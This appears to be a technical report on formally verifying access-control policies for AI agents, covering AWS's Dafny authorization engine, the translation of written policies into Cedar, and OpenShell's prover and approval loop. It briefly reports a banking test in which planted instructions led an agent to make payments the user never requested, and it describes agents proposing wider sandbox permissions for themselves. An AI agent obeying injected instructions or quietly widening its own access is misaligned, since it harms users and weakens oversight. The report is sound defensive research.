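Amazon's authorization engine for AWS handles over a billion requests a second. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe replacing the old Java engine with one written in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier. They proved that the new code meets its specification, then translated it into Java. AWS switched to the new engine in 2024, and it makes decisions three times faster than the old one.

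The specification defines wildcard matching in a few lines that are easy to read but can take exponentially long to run. The production version uses a faster loop that is much harder to follow. Dafny's verifier confirms that the two give the same answer for every pattern and string, so a reviewer who wants to know what a star matches can read the specification instead.

It was harder to establish that the specification described the old engine, which customers already depended on. Chakarov and colleagues wrote the specification by studying the old code and its documentation, then proved 52 properties that they expected to hold. Differential testing of an early version still found 13 differences from the old engine.

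Throughout 2023, the developers also ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, without acting on its decisions. This exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification, which the new code had correctly followed. In one, they had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the specification simple, but the old engine still used them, so the two engines could reach different decisions on the same request. After corrections, the final version made the same decisions as the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.

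Nobody has proved the translator from Dafny to Java correct. Chakarov and colleagues wrote their own so that Java programmers could read and review its output. They use a limited form of translation validation, in which a separate tool checks the generated Java for faults such as unintended side effects. These checks don't show that the Java code makes the same decisions as the Dafny code. They also found several bugs in their translator by compiling random programs with both it and Dafny's standard one and comparing the results.

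The project took four years, and testing and validation accounted for about a third of the effort. At one stage, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, even when the two were unrelated, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. Rewriting the most fragile proofs helped. Few operators of agents have the resources for such a project, but anyone whose agent uses AWS benefits from this one.

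### Carrying the proof into the enforcement code

A correct policy can also go wrong in the last step, when software turns it into machine instructions. Linux's seccomp filters restrict the requests a program may make to the kernel. They are small programs in a language called BPF, and the kernel often compiles them to make them faster. *Jitk*, a 2014 system, compiles the filters with a compiler proved to preserve their meaning. The compiler runs outside the kernel as an OCaml program, so users also have to trust the software that runs OCaml.

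Errors at this stage are common enough to matter. In *Specification and verification in the field*, Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues applied formal methods to the kernel's BPF compilers and found 16 previously unknown bugs in five compilers already in use. They also built and verified a new compiler.

In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) generate the enforcement code together with its proof. They were responding to faults like one in the OPNsense firewall. Its access rules were correct, but the code that applied them accepted any web address containing a permitted piece of text. A user could reach a forbidden address by adding `?api/core/menu` to it.

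Their gate copies the user's role and permissions, up to eight rules, and the request into a block of 75 bytes. A generated C program then accepts the block only if one of the rules matches. Here are two rules for the address /api/policy, leaving out the permissions that each also requires:

| Rule | Methods | Lowest role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET (read), POST (submit) | administrator |
| 2 | GET | operator |

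An operator's POST request is refused because rule 1 requires a higher role and rule 2 covers only GET. The proof holds for every possible block of bytes, and the rules are part of the block, so the owner can edit a rule without redoing the proof. Adding an address requires rerunning the tools, which redo the proof automatically, while adding a new kind of condition requires new proofs.

The drawback is that the language is very simple and has no wildcards in addresses. Iammongkol and colleagues had to expand OPNsense's 201 address patterns into 420 exact addresses. They verified a version of the gate large enough for these addresses in about 17 minutes by splitting it into 64 parts, but the gate they deployed has only eight rules. A similar gate for Reporter would have to list every report by name, and Reporter couldn't read a new one until someone added it.

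Iammongkol and colleagues list nine assumptions, including that the C compiler and the proof tools are correct. Part of their argument is a paper proof that no program has checked. They also rely on a short piece of unproved code that copies each value to its place in the block. If this code put a role in the wrong place, the gate would make a correct decision about the wrong request. They kept the code free of branches and loops so that a person can check it against a table of positions.

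### A model that may drift

An outside company can't compare its checker with the source code of a cloud provider's engine. Stedi, which sells software for processing business data, wanted to show that its employees could never read customers' data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the analyzer the company built for this with the solver Z3. The analyzer sorts roles into those that can perform certain actions, those that can't, and those that need a closer look. In one check, it found an unexpected role that could read files but not write them.

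The analyzer covers neither conditions nor policies attached to resources. Jeon and colleagues planned to add both, and acknowledge that a resource can be shared with identities outside its account. An analyzer that reads only the policies attached to identities would miss that access.

An analyzer that ignores conditions only overestimates access when the condition is on an Allow rule, but it can miss access that people really have when the condition is on a Deny rule. For example, if a rule blocks requests to read payroll from outside the office, an analyzer that drops the condition reports that nobody can read payroll, even though the rule doesn't apply to people in the office.

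Jeon and colleagues report how long the analyzer takes on 1,000 random policies, but they don't report any tests against AWS's real decisions. Even if the model was accurate in January 2023, AWS could later add a type of policy or change how two types interact, and Stedi's proofs would still succeed on the outdated model.

AWS could test its own model more directly. Barnett and colleagues compared their formulas for combined policies with the real engine on about 1,500 cases, covering the ways different types of policy can allow or deny a request, and the results matched in every case. A third program, written from AWS's public documentation, missed two edge cases, and AWS corrected the documentation. An outside company that had followed the documentation carefully could have made the same mistakes.

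Such a company can still send test requests to a spare AWS account and compare the decisions with its model's predictions. It would need to repeat the tests regularly, because it may not hear about every change.

### No proof found across agent enforcement languages

A search of arXiv, a repository of research papers, for work since June 2025 found no system that proves an agent's policy equivalent across two or more enforcement languages. Several recent systems translate agent policies, but they rely on weaker evidence:

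- *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) turns plain English into Rego. It counts a policy as correct if it compiles, passes a style checker and gives the expected answers on test requests.
- Mondl and colleagues turn an agent's instructions into Cedar. They check the result against a schema and have a language model judge whether it matches the instructions.
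- In *ActPlane* (2026), an AI agent translated 607 written policies into operating-system rules for about three cents each. During this step, a compiler checked that each rule was valid, and the agent could try once more if it had made a syntax error.

A rule can compile and still protect the wrong folder. Chernov compared the decisions of two policy systems on 81 requests, but the comparison tested a translation done by hand.

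Firewall researchers have already proved properties of translations between languages. Some of the parts needed to do this for agents exist separately. SymCert can encode Cedar policies, and Zelkova can encode IAM policies. Zelkova's encoder has no machine-checked proof like SymCert's, though Torlak believes the same approach would work for it. Someone would still need to supply the effect mapping between the two, which may be the hardest part to verify because it describes what services do, and neither policy language defines that.

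### Does proof only move trust elsewhere?

Iammongkol and colleagues write of their own gate and Cedar, "Neither approach eliminates trust; both relocate it." A skeptic could go further and argue that an operator who once had to trust a translator now has to trust a solver, a proof checker, several models and the people who wrote them. The word "proved" may also make the operator less careful about testing.

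The objection is correct that something must still be trusted, but it matters what. A translator may be given a kind of rule it has never handled before, and a mistake there affects that one policy without anyone noticing. A widely used solver processes queries from many users, so its errors have more chances to be noticed. The short definition of a star in Amazon's specification is also easier to review than the fast loop that implements it.

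Amazon's experience supports this reply and also shows its limits. The seven mismatches found on live requests came from the specification, not from the proofs or the proof tools. Proof had removed one large source of error, but it still relied on the specification being correct. Chakarov and colleagues found the mismatches because they kept testing after finishing the proofs.

The objection is strongest when nobody has compared the model with the real engine. A proof from such a model may be worth less than a few dozen tests on the engine itself. Sharing code between the translator and the checker is also risky, because both can then misread a pattern such as `*@example.com` in the same way.

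If a solver finds a counterexample, an engineer can send that request to the real engine and see whether it is allowed, so a false alarm is fairly easy to spot. A wrong report that no counterexample exists is harder to catch because there is no request to test. To check such a report, the engineer can run the same query on a second solver, or use a solver that outputs a proof for a small, independent program to check.

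Translation validation is the most practical of the three methods for Reporter because it works with any translator and the policy is small. The operator can then use the solver to generate tests for the engines. For each rule, the solver can find one request that the rule should allow or refuse according to the formulas, and a similar request just outside the rule, such as /reports/payroll/2026/may and /reports/payrolls. Sending these requests to the real gateway and sandbox tests whether the encoders match the engines, and the operator can repeat the tests after every software update.

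## Whether the written policy says what its author wants

A solver can compare Reporter's source policy with a translation because each defines a set of allowed requests, but the author's wishes don't define such a set. Suppose the author wants colleagues to receive their reports and everyone's pay to stay private. Before anyone can check a policy against that wish, somebody has to decide who counts as a colleague and which files reveal pay.

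### From a wish to a rule

| Version | For Reporter |
|---|---|
| Wish | colleagues stay informed and nobody's pay leaks out |
| Instruction | "Send reports to colleagues, but keep pay confidential." |
| Reviewed requirement | "Reporter may send mail to any address ending in @example.com." |
| Source policy | `permit ... when { context.input.to like "*@example.com" }` |

Getting from the wish to the source policy takes judgments about meaning that a solver can't check.

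Even the first half of the instruction has several formal readings. "Colleagues" could mean everyone with a company address or only current employees. "Send reports" could describe what Reporter will usually send or limit what it may send.

| Proposed email | Any company address | Current employees | Only reports, to current employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| /reports/q1 to Alice | allow | allow | allow |
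| /reports/q1 to Sam, a contractor with a company address | allow | refuse | refuse |
| text from a web page to Alice | allow | allow | refuse |
| /reports/q1-salaries to Alice | allow | allow | allow |

The source policy allows any company address, so the proofs about Reporter's mail show only that a translation preserves this reading. Switching to another reading would take more than an edit to the rule. The gateway would need a staff directory to recognize current employees, and it would also need a way to identify which file an email contains to limit mail to reports. Under all three readings, Reporter can send Alice the salary table, so choosing carefully among them would still leave an unintended grant.

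*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the ideal relation between a text and a policy "mutual entailment", meaning that the two agree on every authorization decision in every state the system can reach. No program can check this directly, because plain language is ambiguous. The paper divides the difficulty into three open problems. The first is grounding, or tying words such as "colleague" to data that a policy engine can look up. The second is making the comparison of text and policy reliable, perhaps by restricting how people phrase the text. The third is building translators with a known limit on how far their output can differ from the text, even as the agent's task changes.

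### Drafts and critics

Mondl and colleagues automate the whole process of turning an agent's instructions into Cedar policies. A program builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. A language model then drafts policies from the instructions and the organization's policy documents, and two critics review the draft. One critic is ordinary software that uses Cedar's tools to find syntax errors, terms missing from the schema, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The other is a language model that judges whether the draft matches the instructions. The first model then tries again using their criticism.

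The software critic is reliable, but it checks only form. If a draft let Reporter send mail to `*`, the rule would pass because it is valid Cedar, fits the schema and has an effect. Only the language model could flag that the rule lets Reporter write to anyone.

The test used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with medical records. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) had used language models to write an 88-rule policy for it in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. Mondl and colleagues translated that policy into Cedar, added some rules taken from the code of Hong's tools, and replayed recorded runs to see which runs Cedar would have blocked.

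| Runs that tried to change a record | Blocked |
|---|---|
| ordinary tasks | 253 of 259 |
| tasks designed to provoke violations | 99 of 99 |

The policies blocked nearly everything in both groups, so these figures don't show that the policies can separate proper changes from improper ones. The two rules that fired most often require the user's confirmation before a change, and the recorded agents probably seldom asked for it. Mondl and colleagues wanted to know how much of the written policy their rules covered and did not measure whether agents could still do their work.

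Some requirements changed on the way into Cedar:

| Requirement | Cedar rule |
|---|---|
| use patient data only for patient care | refuse a call whose `purpose` field says anything except "patient care" |
| keep queries narrow | refuse a query for more than 50 records |
| restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change | refuse unless a certain flag is true |

The agent fills in the purpose field itself, so it can write "patient care" on any query. Code outside Cedar reads the conversation and sets the confirmation flag, so a proof about the Cedar rule can't show that the user agreed. Four of the policy's eight sections, on matters such as clinical reasoning and how the agent presents itself, produced no rules.

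No person has to approve the finished policy, although engineers can read it. If nobody notices a wrong rule, the policy engine enforces it.

### Approving the meaning in small pieces

AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, has a reviewer approve the meaning of the requirements before a model writes the policy. In their example, a musician shares an album with her band through an app, and the reviewer makes three kinds of decision:

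1. The reviewer approves the vocabulary. "Band members may download any track" could rely on a role called "band member", but then members of any band could download the album. The alternative is to record who belongs to the band that made it.
2. The reviewer approves a map of which sentences apply to which requests. "The producer may also download any track" probably gives the producer separate access. It could also mean that only a band member who is the producer may download. If the text doesn't make clear whether it lists every permitted case, the system asks.
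3. The reviewer approves one Cedar condition for each sentence, shown in plain English beside the original.

The two readings of "band member" look like this in Cedar:

```
principal.role == "band member"
resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)
```

Vatsa and colleagues point out that if the reviewer approves the wrong vocabulary, no later check can detect the mistake, because all later checks use that vocabulary.

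An ordinary program combines the approved pieces into lower and upper bounds on the policy, called floors and ceilings. The model then writes a policy, and Cedar's analyzer checks it against these bounds. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the rule against downloading tracks under embargo, the analyzer returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The model receives such a request before it tries again, but it can't change the bounds to make its policy pass.

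The method is very reliable when the bounds are fixed, producing a passing policy for all 221 tasks in a benchmark that supplied them. Errors appeared when the system had to work out the bounds from text. On the 200 cases with reference policies, AutoCedar completed 197, and the solver certified that each of these satisfied AutoCedar's own bounds. Yet 19 of them differed from the reference. In 17 of those 19, the floor required access that the reference refused, which is the dangerous kind of error.

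AutoCedar's advantage over writing a policy directly was larger on requirements from real projects in healthcare, education and conference management. Vatsa and colleagues derived 316 requests from these requirements. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270, and its policies decided 268 correctly. Without AutoCedar, the same model could express 253, and its policies decided 109 correctly.

The reviewer can be a person or another language model, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers. They write that if the reviewer approves a wrong piece, "the verifier will faithfully check the wrong boundary." The bounds also cover only actions that the requirements mention. If the model added a rule that let fans delete tracks, no check against the bounds would reject it.

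AutoCedar records which sentence each piece came from, so if a reviewer finds a mistake later, only the affected pieces go back for approval before the model writes a new policy.

### Rules that run and still misread the policy

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses simpler checks. A person first prepares a fixed list of conditions, such as "the user has confirmed", and two tables that record which tools can satisfy each condition and which data it reads. A program splits a company's written policy into clauses. A language model then turns each clause into candidate rules, using only conditions from the list. It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts. Another program repairs or rejects candidates that could never work with the available tools.

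Yu and colleagues tested the system on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired or rejected as unworkable | 37% | 13% |
| Final rules | 10 | 5 |
| Changes that broke the policy, without the rules | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| Changes that broke the policy, with the rules | 2.6% | 6.9% |

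One retail rule was unworkable because it blocked every tool until the user had been identified, including the two tools that identify users. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. In a third domain, telecommunications, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded runs. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay can expose a rule that blocks normal work, but it doesn't reveal when a rule is too permissive, because such a rule blocks nothing.

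An error in the airline rules was harder to see. The policy bars changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers change cabin. The same tool makes both kinds of change, and the compiled rule blocked it for every basic economy booking, including for permitted cabin changes. The reference rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand to measure violations contained the same mistake, so they also refused all 228 recorded calls that the compiled airline rules refused. The mistake surfaced when a language model reviewed individual refusals, though the model misread the clause in one of the four wrong refusals that Yu and colleagues identified.

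Some clauses have no single correct reading. The airline policy requires the user to confirm changes, but one "yes" might cover a single change or a whole list the agent has just announced. Of the same recorded changes by the unprotected agent, 66.3% broke the policy under the stricter reading and 36.8% under the looser one.

The final rules also allowed payments their author would have refused. In a banking test, a rule allowed payments to anyone the user had named or paid before. Attackers planted instructions to send money to their own accounts, and the rules blocked every such transfer. But in 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent instead sent the money to someone the user had paid before. The rule allowed these payments even though the user hadn't asked for them.

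### Translating a rule there and back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) presents a method for checking for errors without a reference policy. A language model turns a written rule into a formula, describes the formula in plain language, and turns that description into a second formula without seeing the original rule. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model tries to identify which of the three translations went wrong and repairs it, up to three times.

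They used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law:

| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 usually attributed errors to the first translation, regardless of where they occurred. When Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the final figures rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife. Both models have since been superseded.

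Equivalence shows that the two formulas agree with each other, and they can agree on a mistake. Here is how that could happen with Reporter:

```
instruction:     send reports to current employees
first formula:   recipient ends with "@example.com"
description:     mail may go to any address ending in @example.com
second formula:  recipient ends with "@example.com"
```

The first translation drops both "reports" and "current", and the rest of the trip faithfully preserves the loss.

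To see how often this happens, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model compare each original rule with its plain-language description. The model judged that about 16% of the rules that had passed the solver check, and 29% of those that had failed, contradicted their descriptions or were unrelated to them. Because the model makes mistakes, one of the paper's authors also judged 25 formulas without seeing the solver's results. A detail was wrong in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed. Passing is therefore some evidence that a formula is faithful, though the sample is small. Failing is weak evidence that it isn't, since 8 of the 11 were faithful.

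Running the first translation many times and taking the most common answer has a similar weakness, because a model tends to repeat its errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes having the model write the rule in two formal languages designed to differ so much in structure that a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the other. Agreement between the two versions is then stronger evidence that the translation is correct. But both versions start from the same text, so comparing them can't recover a condition the author forgot to write.

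### What a person still has to approve

People can also approve each change as it comes up. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) turns help-desk requests into changes to a network's access rules. In its example, giving devices in one laboratory access to another requires changes to the first laboratory's outgoing rules and the second's incoming rules. The system works out both changes, and the people responsible for each set of rules review them.

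| System | What people approve or prepare | If they miss an error |
|---|---|---|
| Mondl and colleagues | nothing, though engineers can audit the Cedar text | the policy engine enforces it |
| Vatsa and colleagues | vocabulary, sentence map and conditions, unless a model reviews them | the solver certifies a policy against the wrong bounds |
| Yu and colleagues | the list of conditions and two tables | the gate enforces it, though replay may expose a rule that blocks normal work |
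| Amrollahi and colleagues | the vocabulary, and the final formulas if safety depends on them | both formulas can contain it and still agree |
| *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* | every proposed change | the wrong access takes effect |

AutoCedar's division of the work looks the most useful for Reporter, because the author answers questions about "colleagues" and "reports" separately, before any policy exists. However, the review takes longer, which risks approval fatigue.

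### Showing reviewers a concrete request

People can judge a single request more easily than a rule. If a policy exceeds its bounds, a solver can turn the violation into a question such as "Should Reporter be able to send the first-quarter report to Sam, a contractor?" The tool should fill in real names and files where it can, because a solver may otherwise choose values that are valid but mean nothing to the reader.

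The same method can help an author choose between two candidate policies, because a solver can find a request that one allows and the other refuses. Two questions are enough to choose among the three readings of Reporter's instruction. The first is whether Reporter may write to Sam. If so, the author meant any company address. If not, the second question is whether Reporter may send Alice text from a web page, and the answer distinguishes the other two readings.

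*LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) applies this idea to first-match lists, where the effect of a new rule depends on its position. The tool finds the existing rules that overlap with the new one, picks the middle one, and shows the user a case where the order of those two rules changes the result. It asks which result they want, uses the answer to rule out half of the possible positions, and repeats the process with the rest. Seven overlapping rules give eight possible positions, so the user has to answer three questions. If they get one wrong, the tool discards the half that contains the right position.

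These questions can reveal only differences between the candidate readings. All three readings allow Reporter to send the salary table to Alice, so the solver would never generate a question about it. An operator should therefore add questions about real files and people, particularly where a wrong policy would do the most harm.

A plain-language description can cover a whole policy, but it may be wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues found that the model sometimes described an exception to a duty as a duty of its own, which reversed the meaning in the second formula. Reporter's payroll prohibition is an exception to a permission, so a reviewer should check that part of any description against a concrete request, such as a read of /reports/payroll/may.

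### How well people judge these aids

The best evidence that such aids help people comes from PolicySummarizer's user study, in which reviewers answered far more questions correctly with its descriptions than with raw policy text. The study tested whether people understood what a policy allowed. There is little evidence on whether they can recognize when a policy differs from what they want, which is a separate task.

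Vatsa and colleagues showed 14 people requirements, an access request and excerpts from two anonymous policies, and asked which policy handled the request better. Participants chose AutoCedar's policy in 82 of 98 answers and the directly written one in 8. Their comments often identified real faults, such as overly broad permissions. But the study recorded preferences and did not score answers as right or wrong. It also gave people two policies to compare, whereas a reviewer usually sees one and has to notice what is missing.

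Experts can disagree about where an error lies. In the round-trip study, the annotator's choice of the translation that first lost the meaning matched the system's in 7 of 11 cases.

The difficulty remains when a language model does the job. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, to judge 159 recorded actions against the clauses that their reference rules covered. It disagreed with those rules on 77. They checked the disagreements and attributed 30 to factual errors by the model and only 3 to gaps in the rules. Another 43 came from clauses that could be read in more than one way. A more accurate model would not settle those, so someone at the company has to say which reading the company wants.

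A more direct experiment would be to plant known mistakes in formal rules and count how many of them reviewers find with each aid. None of the four systems was evaluated this way, so there is little basis for judging how much confidence a human approval should add.

### Whether "sensitive" can go into a policy

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that some of the most important instructions can't be expressed in a formal policy language. "Do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions" rely on words whose meaning depends on context. A quarterly report, for example, may be sensitive only until the company publishes it. The paper still recommends formal policies, but it considers how to translate such instructions an unsolved problem.

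Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They examined three policies for agents with specific jobs and asked which requirements ordinary program code could enforce:

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's arguments or asking the user to confirm. The other five needed a record of earlier actions or of where information came from. The requirements that code couldn't enforce mostly concerned the agent's tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense.

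The 74% applies to policies that were already fairly precise. Hong and colleagues had first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, and only 7 stated verifiable requirements. Another 49 stated none, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The medical policy was also artificial, since language models wrote it after being asked for verifiable rules. Real organizations may have a larger share of vague requirements, or they may have precise ones that researchers haven't collected.

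Both sides can cite a benchmark for sales agents that Hong and colleagues tried to formalize. It includes two almost identical questions about whether a potential customer is qualified. To pass, the agent must refuse one on privacy grounds and answer the other. No rule could satisfy both, which fits the view that "private" resists definition. But trying to write a rule also exposed the inconsistency, which would have gone unnoticed if an agent had been left to interpret "private" for itself.

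An author can often replace a vague requirement with a precise one. Hong and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to offer compensation unless a customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing. The limit of 50 medical records is a similar substitute, since a query for a single record can still be improper. A proof about the substitute does not show how closely it follows the original requirement.

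Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of agent in mind. All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for an agent's whole job concerned agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. An airline can list the conditions for a refund, but the owner of a general assistant can't foresee every way it might cause harm. Hong and colleagues accept that a model may have to judge the harms that the rules don't cover. Switching to a better model, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, reduced the share of customer-service runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%, but that is still far too high for actions that a company needs to rule out.

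A formal policy can also be useful without defining "sensitive" exactly, as long as it errs toward refusal. Reporter's author could let it attach only files from /reports/approved/, a folder Reporter can't change, and have a person decide what goes in. This rule is easy to verify and to translate for any enforcement point that can check which file an email contains. The salary table would stay out of the mail unless someone put it in the folder, and that person would only have to judge that file, not define sensitivity in advance. Colleagues would have to wait for each report to be approved, and the rule would fail if Reporter could copy text from other files into the body of an email.

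## Policy checks in current agent systems

By December 2026, the makers of several agent systems were using solvers to check permissions before agents received them. NVIDIA has added a prover to OpenShell, a sandbox whose single policy file controls files, processes and network connections. Amazon analyzes Cedar policies in AgentCore Policy, which controls tool calls at a gateway. It has also opened a preview of AWS Greenlight, a service that helps companies write such policies. Google has released its verifier for CEL.

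| System | Policy language | Enforcement points | What the solver looks for | If it finds a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | YAML, moving to Cedar | network proxy, Linux kernel | risky new access, or an action above a ceiling | a person reviews the change |
| AgentCore Policy | Cedar | tool gateway | contradictions, conflicts, blanket permissions | AWS rejects the policy |
| Greenlight | Cedar at the gateway | tool gateway or sandbox | conflicts, paths to unapproved resources | the team sees it before approving |
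| CEL verifier | CEL | any software that uses CEL | a difference between two rules, or a broken requirement | the developer gets a counterexample |

Each documented check works within a single policy language. None compares the versions of a policy that different enforcers apply.

### OpenShell: one file, several enforcers

In November 2026, NVIDIA contributed OpenShell, which is open source, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes (CNCF, 2026). Red Hat includes OpenShell in its AI platform as a developer preview.

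The operator writes the policy in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. Different mechanisms enforce its parts, and NVIDIA lets only some of them change while the agent is running:

| Part of the policy | Enforced by | Can change during a run |
|---|---|---|
| files | Landlock | no |
| processes | seccomp and an account without administrator rights | no |
| network | an isolated network and a proxy that uses Open Policy Agent | yes |
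| calls to AI models | a router that sends them to approved servers | yes |

An operator can check the file rules once, before the agent starts. The network rules are harder to settle in advance, because an agent on a long task may need a service nobody listed. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) argues that human review of permissions fails at the scale of agents, and applies methods from earlier proofs about AWS policies.

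### Can data leave, and can the agent write?

The first version of the prover checked a whole policy. Watson (2026), in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*, a proposed code change from March, dropped four advisory checks and kept two yes-or-no questions:

- Can data leave this sandbox?
- Can the agent write despite read-only intent?

Whether data can leave depends on two enforcers, because the agent must be able to read the data and have a connection to send it through. The check initially ignored a setting that covers the agent's working directory, which Watson fixed. For Reporter the answer should be yes, because its job is to mail reports, so a "yes" is a reason to look at the policy but doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

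The question about write access concerns how rules interact. A policy might give one program read-only access to a web service and let another program connect to the same service without inspection. Each rule looks reasonable, but together they don't keep the service read-only. In April, Watson (zredlined on GitHub, 2026) proposed a version of the prover built on the Z3 solver, with a command to run it.

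*Policy Prover*, the guide to a separate tool for OpenShell, describes similar checks. One looks for any file write that can succeed even though the root folder is read-only. If the solver finds a violation, the tool shows the program, destination or path involved. Each query has a default time limit of five seconds. The guide warns that the tool analyzes the policy as written and doesn't model the running agent.

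### Approving a change while the agent waits

In May the developers turned to policy changes. zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, describes what happens after the proxy refuses a request:

1. The agent reads the refusal and proposes a narrow new rule.
2. The gateway adds the rule to a copy of the current policy and compares the prover's findings for the two versions.
3. If there are no new findings, the gateway can approve the rule in about a second. Otherwise a person decides.
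4. The sandbox loads the new policy, and the agent tries again.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* gives an example of a good proposal. Shortened, it lets GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, save files in one folder of one repository:

```
program:  /usr/bin/gh
host:     api.github.com, port 443
allow:    PUT /repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/**
```

A reviewer who finds a proposal too broad can reject it and explain why, and the agent can use the explanation to draft a narrower proposal.

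Automatic approval is off by default, so a person reviews every proposal unless the operator changes the setting. The software originally accepted a misspelled value, such as `autom` for `auto`, and silently kept the manual mode. It failed safely, but the operator could wrongly believe that automatic approval was on. The software now rejects misspelled values.

The prover reports four kinds of new access:

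| Finding | What raises it |
|---|---|
| `link_local_reach` | a connection to addresses where cloud platforms often supply credentials |
| `l7_bypass_credentialed` | a program whose traffic the proxy can't inspect gains access to a service for which the agent has a credential |
| `credential_reach_expansion` | a program gains access to such a service for the first time |
| `capability_expansion` | a program that already had access to such a service gains another type of web request |

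These checks cover permissions from OpenShell's ready-made profiles for services such as GitHub. The May proposal also changed the GitHub profile from read-write to read-only, so an agent that needs to write to GitHub has to ask for permission.

In a demonstration with OpenAI's Codex as the agent, the gateway automatically approved the download of a public file from GitHub. Codex then asked to save a file in a repository. That requires a credential, so the prover reported a finding, and a script standing in for the reviewer approved the request. The run took 74 seconds.

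A change can give an agent new access without producing new findings, as the download did when the agent gained a connection that the old policy refused. zredlined calls a change without findings "provably safe under the model", but that model mostly covers credentials. If Reporter asked to use an outside website that needs no credential, the four checks might find nothing, although the company might not want Reporter to send anything there. Red Hat describes automatic approval as suitable for "low-risk expansions", provided the proposal produces no security notes. An operator who cares where data goes also needs a check against a fixed limit.

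### Staying below a ceiling

NVIDIA (2026) describes such a check as one of OpenShell's main components. The prover determines whether a policy's permissions stay within a ceiling defined by the organization. This containment query is the inclusion test with the ceiling in place of a source policy.

A June prototype shows how the query works. zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover*, represents an action with variables for the program, host, port, layer, method and path. The layer distinguishes a raw connection from web traffic that the proxy inspects. Z3 then looks for an action that satisfies this formula:

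```
the proposed policy allows it  and  the ceiling does not
```

Suppose the ceiling lets `gh` send GET and PUT requests to api.github.com for anything under /repos/acme/site/. Three proposals for the same program would give these results:

| Proposed permission | Answer | Action above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| PUT under /repos/acme/site/docs/ | unsat | none |
| PUT under any /repos/acme/ repository | sat | PUT /repos/acme/payroll/may |
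| any connection to api.github.com | sat | DELETE /repos/acme/site/docs/q1 |

The last proposal contains no method or path, so it covers raw connections as well as every web request to that host. But the prototype never lets a ceiling made up of inspected web requests cover a raw connection, because the proxy could no longer check what the program did with that connection.

The prototype can also compare a proposal with the current policy and score the added access. An exact permission adds little to the score, a wildcard adds more, and replacing inspected requests with a raw connection adds a lot. Operators could let through proposals that score within a set limit and send the others to a reviewer. The solver proves that access has grown, but the scores depend on somebody's judgment of how much each kind of growth matters.

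In June the prototype had no formulas for several features, including prohibitions, address ranges and rules for MCP tools. It reported as unsupported any policy that used one of these features, which prevented automatic approval. A network rule with an exception, like Reporter's payroll prohibition, would therefore have needed human review. zredlined regards the missing features as engineering work and found no major gap between what the policies are meant to do and what Z3 can express. The developers still marked the prototype as not ready to merge.

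NVIDIA claims on its current *OpenShell* product page that the prover can either establish that "modeled permissions" stay within the operator's boundaries or produce a concrete action that exceeds them. The guarantee covers only features that are modeled with formulas, so an operator needs to find out which those are in the installed version.

### Why OpenShell is adopting Cedar

*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons for the change to Cedar: policy comparison is decidable, the language is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to temporal policies, whose decisions depend on earlier actions.

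OpenShell's network rules are already simple enough for Z3 to compare, so decidability alone wouldn't require a new language. Cedar's practical advantage is probably that it comes with an analyzer that already handles prohibitions, groups and missing attributes. OpenShell's developers have to write and test formulas for each feature of their own format.

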